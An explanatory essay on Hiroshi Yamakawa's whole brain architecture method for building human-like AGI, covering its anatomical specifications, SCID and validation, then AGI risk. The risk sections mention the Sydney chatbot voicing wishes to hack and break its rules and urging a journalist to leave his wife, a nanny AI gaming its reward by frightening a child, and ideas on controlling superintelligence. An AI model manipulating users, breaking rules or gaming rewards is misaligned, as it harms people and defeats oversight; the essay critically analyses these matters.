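# Hiroshi Yamakawa's 2021 paper on building artificial general intelligence by referring to the brain

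## What does the paper argue, and where did it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with the breadth of human intelligence, able to solve problems its designers did not foresee. The whole brain architecture (WBA) approach is a proposal to build a human-like AGI from software modules that correspond to regions of the brain and connect to one another as those regions do. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, published in the journal *Neural Networks*, Yamakawa (2021) argues that copying the brain's layout would speed up the development of AGI, and describes a method for turning anatomy into specifications that programmers can work from.

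### Yamakawa and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

Hiroshi Yamakawa received a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1992 and joined Fujitsu Laboratories the same year. In 2014 he founded an AI laboratory at Dwango, a Japanese media company, and directed the laboratory until March 2019. According to his profile, he is now a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo, a director of the AI Alignment Network, and the chair of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), which he co-founded.

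WBAI is a Japanese non-profit that promotes the approach. According to Arakawa and Yamakawa's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016), it was founded in August 2015 and mostly supports other people's research through seminars, hackathons, teaching materials and shared software platforms. In *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa said WBAI's mission was to develop whole brain architecture openly, so that human-friendly AGI would become a public good. He also said that the people involved in WBAI guessed, on average, that human-level AGI would arrive in 2030. WBAI's *The Future of AI*, a lecture summary, set 2030 as the target for completing a human-like AGI. The organisation is still active. In *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, Yamakawa (2026) invited nominations for a 50,000-yen prize for work on brain-inspired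 AGI and announced WBAI's eleventh symposium.

The idea is slightly older than the organisation. Yuuji Ichisugi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, presented *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence* at the 2014 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He proposed that working out the detailed architecture of the whole human brain was a promising route to AGI. His motive was economic, as he expected an ageing country short of resources to need machines that could take over work only people could do. By 2015 engineers in the project were writing BriCA, a platform for connecting and running any number of machine-learning components together. Yamakawa, Masahiko Osawa and Yutaka Matsuo called the approach "a feasible way" toward AGI in the title of a talk listed in the 2016 conference programme of the Asia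 Pacific Neural Network Society (APNNS).

Early efforts to build human-like AGI by referring to the brain lacked a method. According to the University of Tokyo's press release for the 2021 paper, *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (roughly, "Standardising a methodology for developing human-like AGI with reference to the brain"), nobody knew at first how to get from existing neuroscience findings to working brain-like software. In the paper, Yamakawa proposes a way to do this.

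Yamakawa, the sole author, posted a preprint on 6 March 2021. *Neural Networks* published the 18-page article online on 14 September 2021 and in print in volume 144, dated December 2021. According to the preprint, Dwango and a Japanese government research grant funded the work. The abstracts of the two versions differ only in wording, but the body of the paper changed. The preprint describes a specification with two parts, a map of brain circuits and a set of hypotheses about what they compute. The University of Tokyo lists a third part, a description of neural activity in the circuits.

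Yamakawa reviews AGI research only briefly and spends most of the paper on his own procedure for recording the brain's anatomy, proposing functions for it, writing software from the result and checking that software against the brain. He says his main contribution is "a methodology for accumulating data on brain constraints" in a form that software developers can use. He wrote or co-wrote about a quarter of the 61 works in the preprint's reference list. This is unsurprising because the paper brings together several years of one group's work, but it means much of the support for the method comes from the people who invented it.

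### The design-space argument

The case for copying the brain is short enough to write out:

1. An AGI would have to combine many computational mechanisms, machine learning among them.
2. The possible combinations are so numerous that developers are unlikely to hit on a good one by trial and error.
3. The brain is a general intelligence that already works.
4. Developers who restrict themselves to designs laid out like a brain therefore have far less to search, and a working design should still be somewhere in what remains.

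Yamakawa calls the set of possible combinations the design space. A toy calculation, which is not his, illustrates its size. Suppose an AGI needs ten modules, and the only open question is which modules send their output to which others. There are 90 possible one-way connections, each either present or absent, so there are 2^90 possible wiring diagrams, or about 10^27, without counting the choices about what each module computes. If anatomy settles the wiring, one diagram is left, and the remaining work is to find out what each module should compute.

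Probably no one would dispute step 3, but the first two steps are more doubtful, and Yamakawa mostly takes them as given. It isn't obvious that an AGI must combine many different mechanisms rather than be one large network with a fairly uniform structure. The number of possible designs is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find a good one. Training a neural network means adjusting a huge number of numerical settings, but no one does this by trying the combinations in turn. The training procedure works out which way to nudge each setting and improves all of them together. Yamakawa could fairly reply that training only fills in a design that people have already chosen, and that people still choose by trial and error. That seems right, but how much it matters depends on how good the final design has to be, which the argument doesn't establish.

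Step 4 rests on the central hypothesis of the WBA approach, which is that the functions of the brain can be reproduced by combining machine-learning modules, each with a well-defined function. If the hypothesis is false, nobody could copy the brain one module at a time, though it may still be a good example of general intelligence.

Yamakawa offered some evidence for it in the 2017 interview. Convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images, had by then overtaken the human visual system at image recognition, and deep learning had produced very accurate speech recognition. He put the number of neurons in the human neocortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) at roughly 14 billion, and told the Future of Life Institute that "about half of those can be partially explained with deep learning." "Partially" could mean a little or a lot. And although a network that names pictures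 as well as people do shows that software can do the job of one brain region, it doesn't show that the rest of the brain divides into jobs of that kind, or that separately built modules will add up to general intelligence once connected.

The preprint also argues from evolution. Yamakawa concedes that treating a natural organ as though an engineer had designed it might lead nowhere, but he argues that natural selection shaped the brain, so its physical mechanisms often serve a purpose that a researcher can hope to identify. This is a reasonable basis for trying the approach but a weaker one for expecting it to succeed, since a mechanism can serve several purposes and evolved functions need not be neatly separated. Yamakawa also writes that when software covers the whole brain and all its mechanisms seem to work together, "something may still be lacking", and he expects the missing pieces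 to become apparent at that stage.

There is a further gap between steps 3 and 4. The working example is the human brain, but data on it are thin, so the method fills in regions outside the neocortex largely with data from monkeys and rodents. Yamakawa calls the resulting map "chimeric". The substitution may do little harm because mammalian brains have a lot in common, but nobody has observed a brain with this combination of parts thinking.

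The restriction could also rule out too much. If anatomists' best guess about a brain region is wrong, developers who follow it will be searching only among designs that don't work. Yamakawa recognizes this danger, so his method lets researchers register rival hypotheses about the same circuit, even contradictory ones. But each rival hypothesis adds back some of the search that the anatomy was supposed to remove.

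The preprint does not test the claim, implied by "accelerating" in its title, that using the brain as a guide speeds up development. It reports no experiment comparing how long one team takes to build a system with this guide and how long another takes to build the same system without it. The claim about speed is a prediction that follows from the argument, so it is no better supported than the argument's premises.

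Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues (2021) give an outside view of those premises in *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, written for a special issue on AI and brain science in the same volume of the journal. They agree that the brain can serve as an "evolutionarily-validated template for intelligence", honed over millions of years for adaptability, speed and energy efficiency, and they think that borrowing more from it may make AI more capable. But they also say that brain-like systems are clearly unnecessary for some of AI's goals, citing programs that had matched or beaten people at chess, Go, poker and StarCraft II. Such programs learn by backpropagation, which traces a network's errors back through its layers and corrects each one, and Macpherson and colleagues find little evidence that the brain learns like that. This mismatch does little to weaken Yamakawa's argument, because he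 wants to copy the connections between populations of neurons and would fill the modules with whatever learning algorithm works. The programs' success is a bigger problem for his argument, because it shows that people can find very good designs without an anatomical map, although games are narrow tasks and he wants general intelligence.

Yamakawa also saw a benefit besides speed. He told the Future of Life Institute that an AI designed to think like a human would be comparatively easy to communicate with, even after it surpassed human intelligence. This reason could still hold if the argument about speed failed.

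### Three obstacles to copying a brain

Even if the argument is sound, someone still has to understand the brain well enough to copy it. After several years of trying, the approach's supporters had a clear idea of why that was hard. The University of Tokyo names three obstacles.

Few people know both neuroscience and software development, and training more is difficult. The relevant findings also cover the entire brain, and no one can keep enough of them in mind to design software that combines all the brain's functions. It is also unclear how much detail to copy. A programmer who is told only that the hippocampus is important for memory learns almost nothing about what code to write, but a list of every cell and synapse would overwhelm them with facts that may have no bearing on behaviour.

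Yamakawa addresses the shortage of people by splitting the job. Those who understand the brain write a specification in a standard format, the brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers build from it without needing to know much neuroscience. Because the format is standard, many contributors can add to the same store of data, and no one person has to master it all. He chooses the mesoscopic level of detail, the scale of populations of neurons, which lies between whole brain regions and single cells. As he notes in the abstract, a map of connections does not reveal what the connected parts compute, so he proposes a procedure called structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID), which generates hypotheses about function that fit the anatomy.

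Splitting the job reduces the first obstacle but doesn't remove it. Whoever writes the specification still needs both kinds of knowledge, because the software diagram must also be faithful to the anatomy. The programmers mostly cannot tell a good specification from a bad one, which the preprint acknowledges by calling for the data to be inspected and certified before anyone uses them.

The obstacles also bear on the main argument. Copying the brain saves developers some searching, but they have to find out what the brain is like. The approach is faster only if this research takes less time than the searching it saves, and the design-space argument covers only the time saved.

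### The other routes, as Yamakawa saw them in 2021

Yamakawa put the number of AGI projects at 72 at the end of 2020, a figure from a survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. The figure is now out of date, but it helps explain his worry that work on AGI had "a tendency to diverge", with each group building something that no other group could use.

Some of the researchers Yamakawa compared himself with designed cognitive architectures by hand. A cognitive architecture is a program that uses the same fixed set of components, such as memories, goals and rules for choosing an action, for every task. The best-known examples are SOAR, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, and ACT-R, the work of the psychologist John Anderson. Like the WBA approach, they are based on the belief that general intelligence needs an overall plan, but their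 plans came from theories of how people think and solve problems. Two theorists can divide the mind differently, with no obvious way to decide between them. Yamakawa wanted to use anatomy to decide. If two programs both contain a part that corresponds to the same brain circuit, their developers know which parts to compare and combine. Without a common reference, he argued, programs written separately for different tasks cannot be merged.

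Leading deep-learning laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind were less concerned with an overall plan. The preprint cites two of their successes, both recent at the time: OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Yamakawa expected to build his own modules with deep learning, and he lists the standard toolkits TensorFlow and PyTorch among the platforms that could run them. But he doubted how anyone would get from successful components to a general intelligence. According to the University of Tokyo, many people in the 2010s had expected to reach AGI mainly by combining machine-learning devices, but there turned out to be too many ways of combining them. DeepMind also drew on neuroscience, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis had co-written a 2017 review, which the preprint cites, on what AI could learn from the field. Yamakawa proposed to adopt the brain's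 overall architecture rather than take ideas from it one at a time, as DeepMind did.

Whole-brain simulation follows the brain much more closely than Yamakawa's approach does. Its supporters want to reproduce the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to produce intelligence, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The preprint cites the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue, and a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. Yamakawa set this route aside for the time being. Even for his own, much coarser map, he wrote, neuroscience was "still far from acquiring ideal information". Researchers had region-by-region counts of neurons for the mouse but no comprehensive equivalent for humans, and a simulation would need far more data than neuron counts. He also thought that much of the finer detail was unnecessary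 for reproducing human abilities, and that developers who tried to include it would get bogged down.

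## How does the method turn brain anatomy into working software?

### Choosing the level of detail

Yamakawa describes the brain at the mesoscopic level partly because finer detail, such as the chemistry inside each neuron, would make the software hard to design and need a lot of computing power to run. He chose the smallest unit at that level based on both software engineering and biology.

When one software component calls another, it passes values called arguments, and both components must interpret each argument the same way. Yamakawa looked for an equivalent in the brain. He notes that a receiving neuron identifies a sender's type through biochemical contact with the tip of the sender's axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. Neurons of one type in one region are therefore interchangeable to the receiver, so he treats the whole population as sending a single argument, which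 can be a long list of numbers. He calls such a population a uniform circuit, and it is the smallest unit in the anatomical map.

Some evidence suggests that the uniform circuit is the right unit. In a few well-studied regions, the variables in computational models of behaviour correspond to uniform circuits. For most of the brain, this correspondence is a working assumption.

### The two halves of the specification

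The anatomical half of the brain reference architecture (BRA) is the brain information flow (BIF), a directed graph, or set of points joined by arrows. The points are circuits of any size, from one uniform circuit to the whole loop between the neocortex and the basal ganglia. The arrows are connections, or bundles of axons. In the preprint, a uniform circuit is the "ideal" starting point for a connection. The University of Tokyo requires every connection to start from a uniform circuit but lets it end at any circuit, so each arrow carries only one kind of signal.

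Every circuit's entry in the BIF gives its label, its parts, the animal species the data came from, and references. For a uniform circuit, contributors also enter the neurotransmitter, the number of cells, and whether those cells excite or inhibit their targets. For a connection, they enter its two ends and the species, and where possible the transmitter and the approximate number of axons. Programmers can use these counts when deciding how large to make the corresponding parts of a neural network.

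Much of this information doesn't exist for humans. In mice, researchers can estimate the number of axons between two regions by multiplying the number of neurons in one by the share of its output that goes to the other. The only brain-wide neurotransmitter data Yamakawa could find in 2021 came from fruit flies, though he thought the gap was minor because neuroscientists had studied the transmitters of the main regions in detail. The species labels let a reader see which parts of the mixed human, monkey and rodent map came from which animal, but not whether a connection found in a rat also exists in a person.

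Yamakawa had only a prototype database for this, built with Semantic MediaWiki, an extension of the software behind Wikipedia. Someone with expertise in neuroscience read papers and typed the findings into a spreadsheet, and a conversion tool loaded them into the database. *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) later gave contributors instructions for preparing the data.

The third part of the specification records neural activity, and the University of Tokyo calls it neural behavior and process (NBP). Contributors can describe the activity in words or enter it as data. The preprint lacks this part, but Yamakawa already wanted to check proposed functions against neural activity.

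The functional half is the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). Software engineers use component diagrams to show what each part of a program does and what the parts pass to one another. In an HCD, each component corresponds to a circuit in the BIF. The diagram is hypothetical because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way. Programmers build each software project from a particular HCD.

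### An example from the basal ganglia

Yamakawa illustrates the format with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help an animal choose what to do. According to a well-known theory, they carry out actor-critic reinforcement learning, a way of learning from rewards. The critic predicts future reward, and the actor estimates the value of each available action. Both learn from the temporal-difference (TD) error, which measures how much the latest events differed from the prediction.

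In the BIF, one uniform circuit is the matrix, the larger of two compartments of a structure called the striatum. It corresponds to the component in the HCD that calculates action values. Another uniform circuit, the substantia nigra pars compacta, corresponds to the component that calculates the TD error. The arrow that leaves it carries dopamine in the anatomical diagram and the TD error in the software diagram. *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates* describes the same theory, with the critic's role falling to the striosomes, the other compartment of the striatum. It gives the error as

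TD error = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward predicted from a given state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an invented example, a rat at a junction expects 4 units of reward. It turns left, immediately gets 1 unit, and reaches a place from which it expects 6 more. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 2.4. The left turn went better than predicted, so the critic raises its estimate for the junction and the actor raises the value of turning left. If the theory is correct, a burst of dopamine represents this error.

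A programmer could write this component without knowing what dopamine is, which is the purpose of the format. But this example is among the easiest, because neuroscientists had proposed the actor-critic account years earlier and Yamakawa adapted his diagram from existing work, including a 2008 paper by Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv. He acknowledges that researchers have described the operating principles of only a few brain regions, so someone still has to devise the HCDs for the rest.

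### Proposing functions that fit the anatomy

Structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID) is Yamakawa's attempt to derive a hypothetical component diagram (HCD) from brain anatomy. Researchers usually find out what a neural circuit does by recording from it while something in the environment changes and looking for activity that follows the change. This has worked well near the senses and muscles, and for cells whose activity has an obvious meaning, such as the place cells of the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In most of the brain, the activity mixes many kinds of information and is hard to interpret, but anatomical data cover nearly the whole brain, at least in rodents.

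The method has three steps. Researchers first map the anatomy of a brain region, settle on the overall job it does (its top-level function), and check that some arrangement of software components could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. They do these first tasks in parallel because the right boundaries for the region depend on its job and vice versa. Next, they break the job into smaller functions in as many ways as they can think of, matching each version to the circuits and connections in the BIF. Finally, they reject the versions that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development, and add the rest to the BRA.

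The check in the opening step limits the method because it requires researchers to already have a workable component diagram. They can use SCID to locate a familiar kind of computation in the brain, but it won't easily give them one that nobody has thought of. This isn't much of a problem for navigation, which engineers know how to program, but it could be a serious one for whatever makes human intelligence general. Yamakawa lists imagination among the functions to which people were applying SCID in 2021, and it is much less clear what a component diagram for imagination would look like.

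SCID is most attractive in brain regions where recordings are hard to interpret, but researchers also have the fewest findings there to help them reject a bad hypothesis.

### Path integration in the entorhinal cortex

According to Yamakawa, the first HCD made with SCID appeared in *Identifying Core Regions for Path Integration on Medial Entorhinal Cortex* (Fukawa, Aizawa and colleagues, 2020). Path integration is how an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Neuroscientists already attributed it to the medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, and Fukawa and colleagues wanted to know which of its layers did the calculation.

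Fukawa and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, mostly on rodents, drew a diagram of the connections around the region and the cell types in each part, and then wrote out an algorithm. To calculate the current position, the responsible circuit must receive the previous position, head direction and speed. It must also send the result to the hippocampus, which corrects accumulated errors using what the animal sees. To predict the animal's next position, the circuit also needs the animal's expected speed. They turned the algorithm into a list of requirements and checked seven candidates against it, five within the medial entorhinal cortex and two in neighbouring areas.

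| Requirement | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| Contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations | All seven: layer II stellate cells, layer II pyramidal cells, layers III, Va and Vb, presubiculum, parasubiculum |
| Has a route to the parts of the hippocampus that correct errors | Five: layer II stellate cells, layers III and Vb, presubiculum, parasubiculum |
| Receives the expected speed | Two: layer II stellate cells, layer III |
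| Receives the corrected previous position | The same two |
| Receives head direction | The same two |
| Receives current speed | Undecided, because the source of the speed signal was unknown |

Every rejection was based on an anatomical connection that was missing or could not play the required role, so the study is decent evidence that the brain's wiring can narrow down where a function is located.

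The requirement about expected speed ruled out three candidates, more than any other requirement, but it is also the least certain. Nobody knew where the brain calculates expected speed, so Fukawa and colleagues first used the same kind of elimination to find the location. They assumed that the calculation compares two recent positions, looked for circuits with inputs from two separate parts of the hippocampal formation, and arrived at layers III and Vb. But the two inputs may not carry positions from different moments, and if they don't, some of the rejected candidates become possible again.

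The study is also narrower than SCID as Yamakawa describes it. Fukawa and colleagues, who do not use the terms SCID or HCD, tried one algorithm in several places and planned to write another only if it fitted nowhere. SCID calls for many different ways of dividing up the function, which is a larger and less certain task, and their paper doesn't show how well that works.

### What happens when several hypotheses survive

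Even with one algorithm, Fukawa and colleagues were left with three complete arrangements that fit their evidence. They ruled out having one circuit calculate both expected speed and position, so if layer III calculates the speed, only the stellate cells can do the path integration. If layer Vb calculates the speed, either candidate can. They leaned toward the stellate cells for path integration, partly because disabling those cells impairs spatial learning, but they called this conjecture.

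Yamakawa allows the BRA to contain contradictory hypotheses to handle cases like this. Each must pass inspection, but nobody has to choose between them early, when there is no way to tell which will be best for software. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) add in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* that engineers who aren't experts on the brain benefit from having every candidate that neuroscientists cannot clearly rule out.

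Keeping rival hypotheses seems better than forcing a choice on thin evidence, but it could add back a lot of search. For illustration, if thirty regions each kept two hypotheses, there would be about a billion combinations for the whole brain. Developers could avoid most of that search by testing regions separately, if a region's faults show up when it runs alone, but some faults will probably appear only when the regions work together.

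Taniguchi and colleagues show how people may choose in practice. They designed a model of the hippocampus and its surroundings by matching it to simultaneous localization and mapping, the technique a robot uses to map a place while tracking its own position in it. Where the neuroscience was uncertain, they chose a reasonable engineering model that was feasible to build, and they ended up with one plausible HCD. This is a sensible way to get a working design, but in those places they narrowed the search by engineering judgement rather than by evidence from the brain. Yamakawa and colleagues have since proposed a "function-oriented" version of SCID, which the University of Tokyo lists among its 2023 publications.

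### Building the software and merging it

Once a team has an HCD, it has to write and connect the components. Machine-learning components rarely behave exactly as their designers intended, and Yamakawa warns that a system made of several becomes rapidly harder to control. He recommends stub-driven development. A stub is a simple stand-in for a component that doesn't exist yet. The team first builds the whole system from stubs that follow hand-written rules, then gradually replaces them with components that learn.

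In the basal ganglia example, the stub for the TD error could be the one-line formula above, and the action values could come from a short table. If the system stopped working after a neural network replaced the table, the team would know to look for the fault in the network. The technique suits components whose function someone can write as rules. Nobody can write good rules for recognizing objects in a photograph, so a system with a visual cortex would probably have to start in a very simple artificial world.

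The steps so far produce software for one task, but an AGI has to use what it learned on one task to help with another. Yamakawa addresses this with merge development, which he explains using two imaginary programs. One takes in data at component A and outputs its result at component E, while the other starts at B and ends at F. Two teams writing these programs independently might produce middle sections with nothing recognizable in common, even where they do similar work. If both teams follow the BRA, however, each middle section will contain components C and D, tied to the same two brain circuits. The teams can then keep whichever version of C is more faithful to the brain, or write a new one that combines the advantages of both.

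Finding the matching components is easier than merging them. Yamakawa notes that one circuit may perform different functions in different HCDs, so the two versions of C might have little in common except the circuit they correspond to. The more brain-like version may be useless for the other program's task. The remaining option is to write a new component that does both jobs, but merge development was only a plan in 2021, and the preprint gives no procedure for writing one.

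### Checking the result against the brain

Software can depart from the brain when researchers write the specification, called the brain reference architecture (BRA), or when programmers follow it. Yamakawa's method checks the first step for adequacy, which is how well the BRA agrees with neuroscience, and the second for fidelity, which is how well the software agrees with the BRA.

To be adequate, an entry in the BIF must be new to the database and have support from neuroscience, normally in at least one peer-reviewed article. That is a low bar, because single findings often fail to hold up. An HCD must meet two conditions. First, its components must together be able to perform the region's function. Second, the diagram must be consistent with the BIF in its structure, the behaviour of its components and the process by which it reaches its goal. An HCD can pass without a working program.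 Taniguchi and colleagues ran no new simulations, and argued that their model met the first condition because existing robot-mapping systems already performed similar functions. In the preprint, the certification process that would apply these conditions is still a proposal.

For fidelity he lists four measures:

- Structural similarity is how closely the software's layout matches the BIF.
- Functional similarity is how closely a component's behaviour during a task, such as its timing, matches the design in the HCD.
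- Activity reproducibility is how well a component reproduces features of the neural activity in the corresponding circuit.
- Performance is how well the software as a whole does its tasks.

Structural similarity and performance are easier to apply to a complete system. The other two are better suited to testing single components and choosing between versions in a merge.

The four measures aren't equally informative about the brain. A team that follows its specification will almost automatically score well on structural similarity, even if the specification is wrong. Performance matters a great deal for AGI, but a program can perform well without resembling a brain at all. Activity reproducibility compares the program's activity with recordings from real neurons, so it is a harder test, provided that the designers didn't use the same recordings to write the HCD. The preprint sets no scale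 or pass mark for any of the measures, and gives no rule for what to do when their results conflict.

Yamakawa describes these as methods that researchers had "explored", and he names better measures of behaviour as an important task for the future. In the abstract of the journal version, he still wrote that how to evaluate biological plausibility remained to be examined. He also suggests a test that would be difficult to pass by accident, in which researchers disable part of the software and see whether it fails in the way that people do after an injury to the corresponding part of the brain.

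## What does the paper say about the risks of AGI?

Yamakawa says very little about the risks of AGI. In the preprint, he does not discuss whether an AGI might harm people or escape their control. The only risk he mentions in his own argument is that developers might consider too narrow a range of designs, which is one reason he lets the BRA hold contradictory hypotheses. He also cites two surveys of AGI projects whose titles include "for ethics, risk, and policy", but only for facts about the projects, such as how many there were. The abstract of the journal version doesn't mention the dangers of AGI either, but Yamakawa revised the body of the paper before publication, so the published version might discuss them.

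The paper omits safety, which can be reasonable for an engineering paper. The omission is noticeable here because Yamakawa wants to speed up the arrival of AGI with abilities "similar to or beyond those of humans", and because four years earlier he told an interviewer that advanced AI could add to the risk of human extinction.

### The passages that bear on safety

Yamakawa comes closest to discussing the risks of AGI in a paragraph about applications. He expects AI built from the BRA to reproduce human abilities almost exactly. He writes that its greatest use would be to give people an AI that feels familiar to communicate with, but he doesn't present this as a safety measure.

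He also suggests that researchers could use such systems to study mental illness and cognitive impairment, and that findings about human impairment might help with "problematic behavior" in brain-inspired AI. If a system became impulsive, for example, its developers could start by checking the components that match brain regions where damage makes people impulsive. This approach might work for faults that resemble human ones, but it would be little help with an AI that works exactly as built and pursues a harmful goal, because that AI isn't impaired.

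Finally, he thinks the models could be used for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. He gives no reason in the preprint for wanting this, but in 2017 he listed uploading among the ways that intelligence might survive even if humanity in its present form did not.

### What Yamakawa said in 2017

The Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017) of its interview with Yamakawa has much more on risk. He expected a human-like AI to be easier to communicate with and easier to give "the same behavior and sense of values as humans". His example was a childcare AI, which would need to understand a child's feelings. He said this seemed equivalent to value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values.

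Someone can understand another person's feelings without caring about them, as con artists do. Being easy to talk to doesn't make an AI safe either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an early chatbot called Sydney that could summarize news, plan holidays and hold long conversations. It also told a journalist that it wanted to hack computers and break its rules, and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Sydney wasn't structured like a brain, so it isn't evidence of how a brain-like AI would behave. But it shows that developers can make an AI easy to talk to without copying the brain, so ease of communication is a weaker reason for the approach than it was in 2017.

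Yamakawa worried most about the number of people able to destroy humanity. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he contrasted people holding bamboo spears in a large field with people holding bombs in a small room. Ten people in the room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. He proposed estimating a "half-life" for humanity from the number of people with such power and the share who would use it, though he doubted the value of the answer.

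Some invented numbers illustrate the idea. If 10 million people could each destroy the world, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the yearly risk would be about 1% and the half-life about 69 years. With only 100 such people, the half-life would be about 7 million years.

This worry conflicts with his plan to develop AGI openly. WBAI's stated aim was to make human-friendly AGI a public good, and Yamakawa argued that if many people built it together, it would be hard for anyone to monopolize it. Openness does guard against a monopoly, but if an AGI could help someone build a weapon capable of killing everyone, sharing it with all of humanity would give more people the means to build one. Yamakawa suggested a network kill switch as one way to limit AI running in the cloud. Such a switch works only on machines its operator can reach, and anyone with a public design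 could run a copy elsewhere.

### From safeguard to go-between

In his other work, Yamakawa did not always rely on AI resembling people. In *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances* (2018), he argued that society would have to let AI decide some of its rules because people could not change them fast enough. He called the design of that AI's value function, the standard by which it judges outcomes, "critically important".

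In his 2019 paper "Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society", reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yamakawa asks whether a society of AI agents could stay peaceful and stable enough to settle human conflicts. He argues that people fight partly because of their biology, since death is irreversible and they judge one another's goals by appearance. Software agents can be stored and restarted, so they may be less attached to staying alive, and on his account such differences from humans would make them better peacekeepers.

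In a short essay, *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (roughly, "Human-brain-type AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) gives brain-likeness a different purpose. He expects that people will struggle to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are, and thinks current alignment research is limited because it treats superintelligence as a tool. He would rather recognize it as a holder of rights and have it and humanity adjust to each other, with a human-like AGI as the go-between. That AGI could think almost as fast as a superintelligence but in a human way, so it could explain each side to the other. It could also argue within a society of superintelligences for humanity's continued existence.

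In 2017 Yamakawa said that this approach might produce the first AGI. By 2024 he was planning for the possibility that someone else would build it first. He writes that, whoever builds the first AGI, people should be ready to convert the earliest ones into a human-brain type, so he intends to publish a design as soon as possible. He does not explain in the essay how to convert a finished AGI, or why its owners or the AGI itself would agree to it.

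Much of his recent writing on risk doesn't depend on the brain. In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) propose a field devoted to human survival and welfare in case people cannot control superintelligence. In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) puts forward a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", that advanced AI may arrive at benevolent values under certain conditions. He also proposed an "AI immune system", in which AIs monitor and control rogue AIs, in a lecture described in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. One reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, his 2025 statement of these ideas, objected that living with superintelligence as equals would first require solving the alignment or control problem. Another replied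 that the manifesto calls for more work on that problem and doesn't assume humans and superintelligence would be equals.

Even so, Yamakawa has not dropped the idea. The contents page of *Artificial Intelligence* Vol. 41 No. 2 (2026), the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, lists an article by him and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji on the "enduring value" of "human brain-morphic AGI".

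### Would a brain-like AGI have human motives?

Steven Byrnes, who has written a long series on brain-like AGI safety, considers it an open technical problem. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he describes the brain as combining large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex, with specific evolved reflexes. According to a summary, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he expects such an AGI to have an explicit reward function, a rule that scores how well things are going for it, and thinks alignment depends heavily on how people design that rule.

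If he is right, developers could copy the parts of the brain that learn without copying the innate parts that make some outcomes rewarding. The formula for the TD error, for example, specifies how to learn from the reward r, but someone still has to decide what r rewards. Suppose an AI nanny receives a reward whenever the child is quiet. It might learn to comfort the child or to frighten the child into silence, and the component modelled on the basal ganglia would be working correctly in both cases.

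The WBA approach is meant to cover the whole brain, so it could copy the innate parts too, and the preprint's overview diagram includes the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. But the method has the least to work with for these parts. Because the map is chimeric, many of the circuits behind an AI's basic drives would come from monkeys and rodents. Yamakawa also acknowledges that the missing neurotransmitter data may be needed for subcortical regions. A component diagram for compassion would probably be as hard to draw as one for imagination.

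Upbringing matters as well. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that an AI would not grow as a human does unless it acquired knowledge as a child does. An AGI with human motives might therefore need human-like drives and something like a childhood. Developers in a hurry could leave out both, because an AI may not need compassion to be generally intelligent. I think this objection largely defeats the claim that brain-like AI would have human values by default, but it doesn't rule out building one that does.

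### Are humans a safe model?

Even if the copying worked and the AGI had ordinary human motives, it could still be dangerous, since people with those motives commit murder and start wars. The harm people do is limited partly because each person has limited power and others can stop them. An AGI might not have those limits. Yamakawa expected that a human-level AGI could soon be running great numbers of AI researchers around the clock, and that AI might then match the combined intelligence of all humanity within "a few days or a few months".

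Yamakawa's own argument about bombs in a small room makes the difficulty worse. If the danger is that too many humans will hold destructive power, a human-like AGI with the same power adds another holder of that power. He told the Future of Life Institute that the risk would increase further if advanced AIs became decision-makers themselves.

The best reply is that people have long experience with human greed, jealousy and self-deception, and have built laws and institutions to deal with them, but have no such experience with a completely different kind of mind. If AGI is coming anyway, a familiar danger may be better than an unfamiliar one. That seems reasonable, but it only supports the claim that human-like AI may be preferable to a less familiar kind, which is much weaker than the claim that it is safe.

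### Could people understand it better?

The stronger argument for making AI brain-like is that people could see what it was doing. Yamakawa calls this "brain-based interpretability" in his 2024 essay. If each part of the software corresponds to a part of the brain, researchers can use what they know about the brain to interpret the AI's computations, including those related to pain and empathy. He expects this to also help with ordinary alignment work. The argument holds even if the AI has bad motives, as long as people can detect them.

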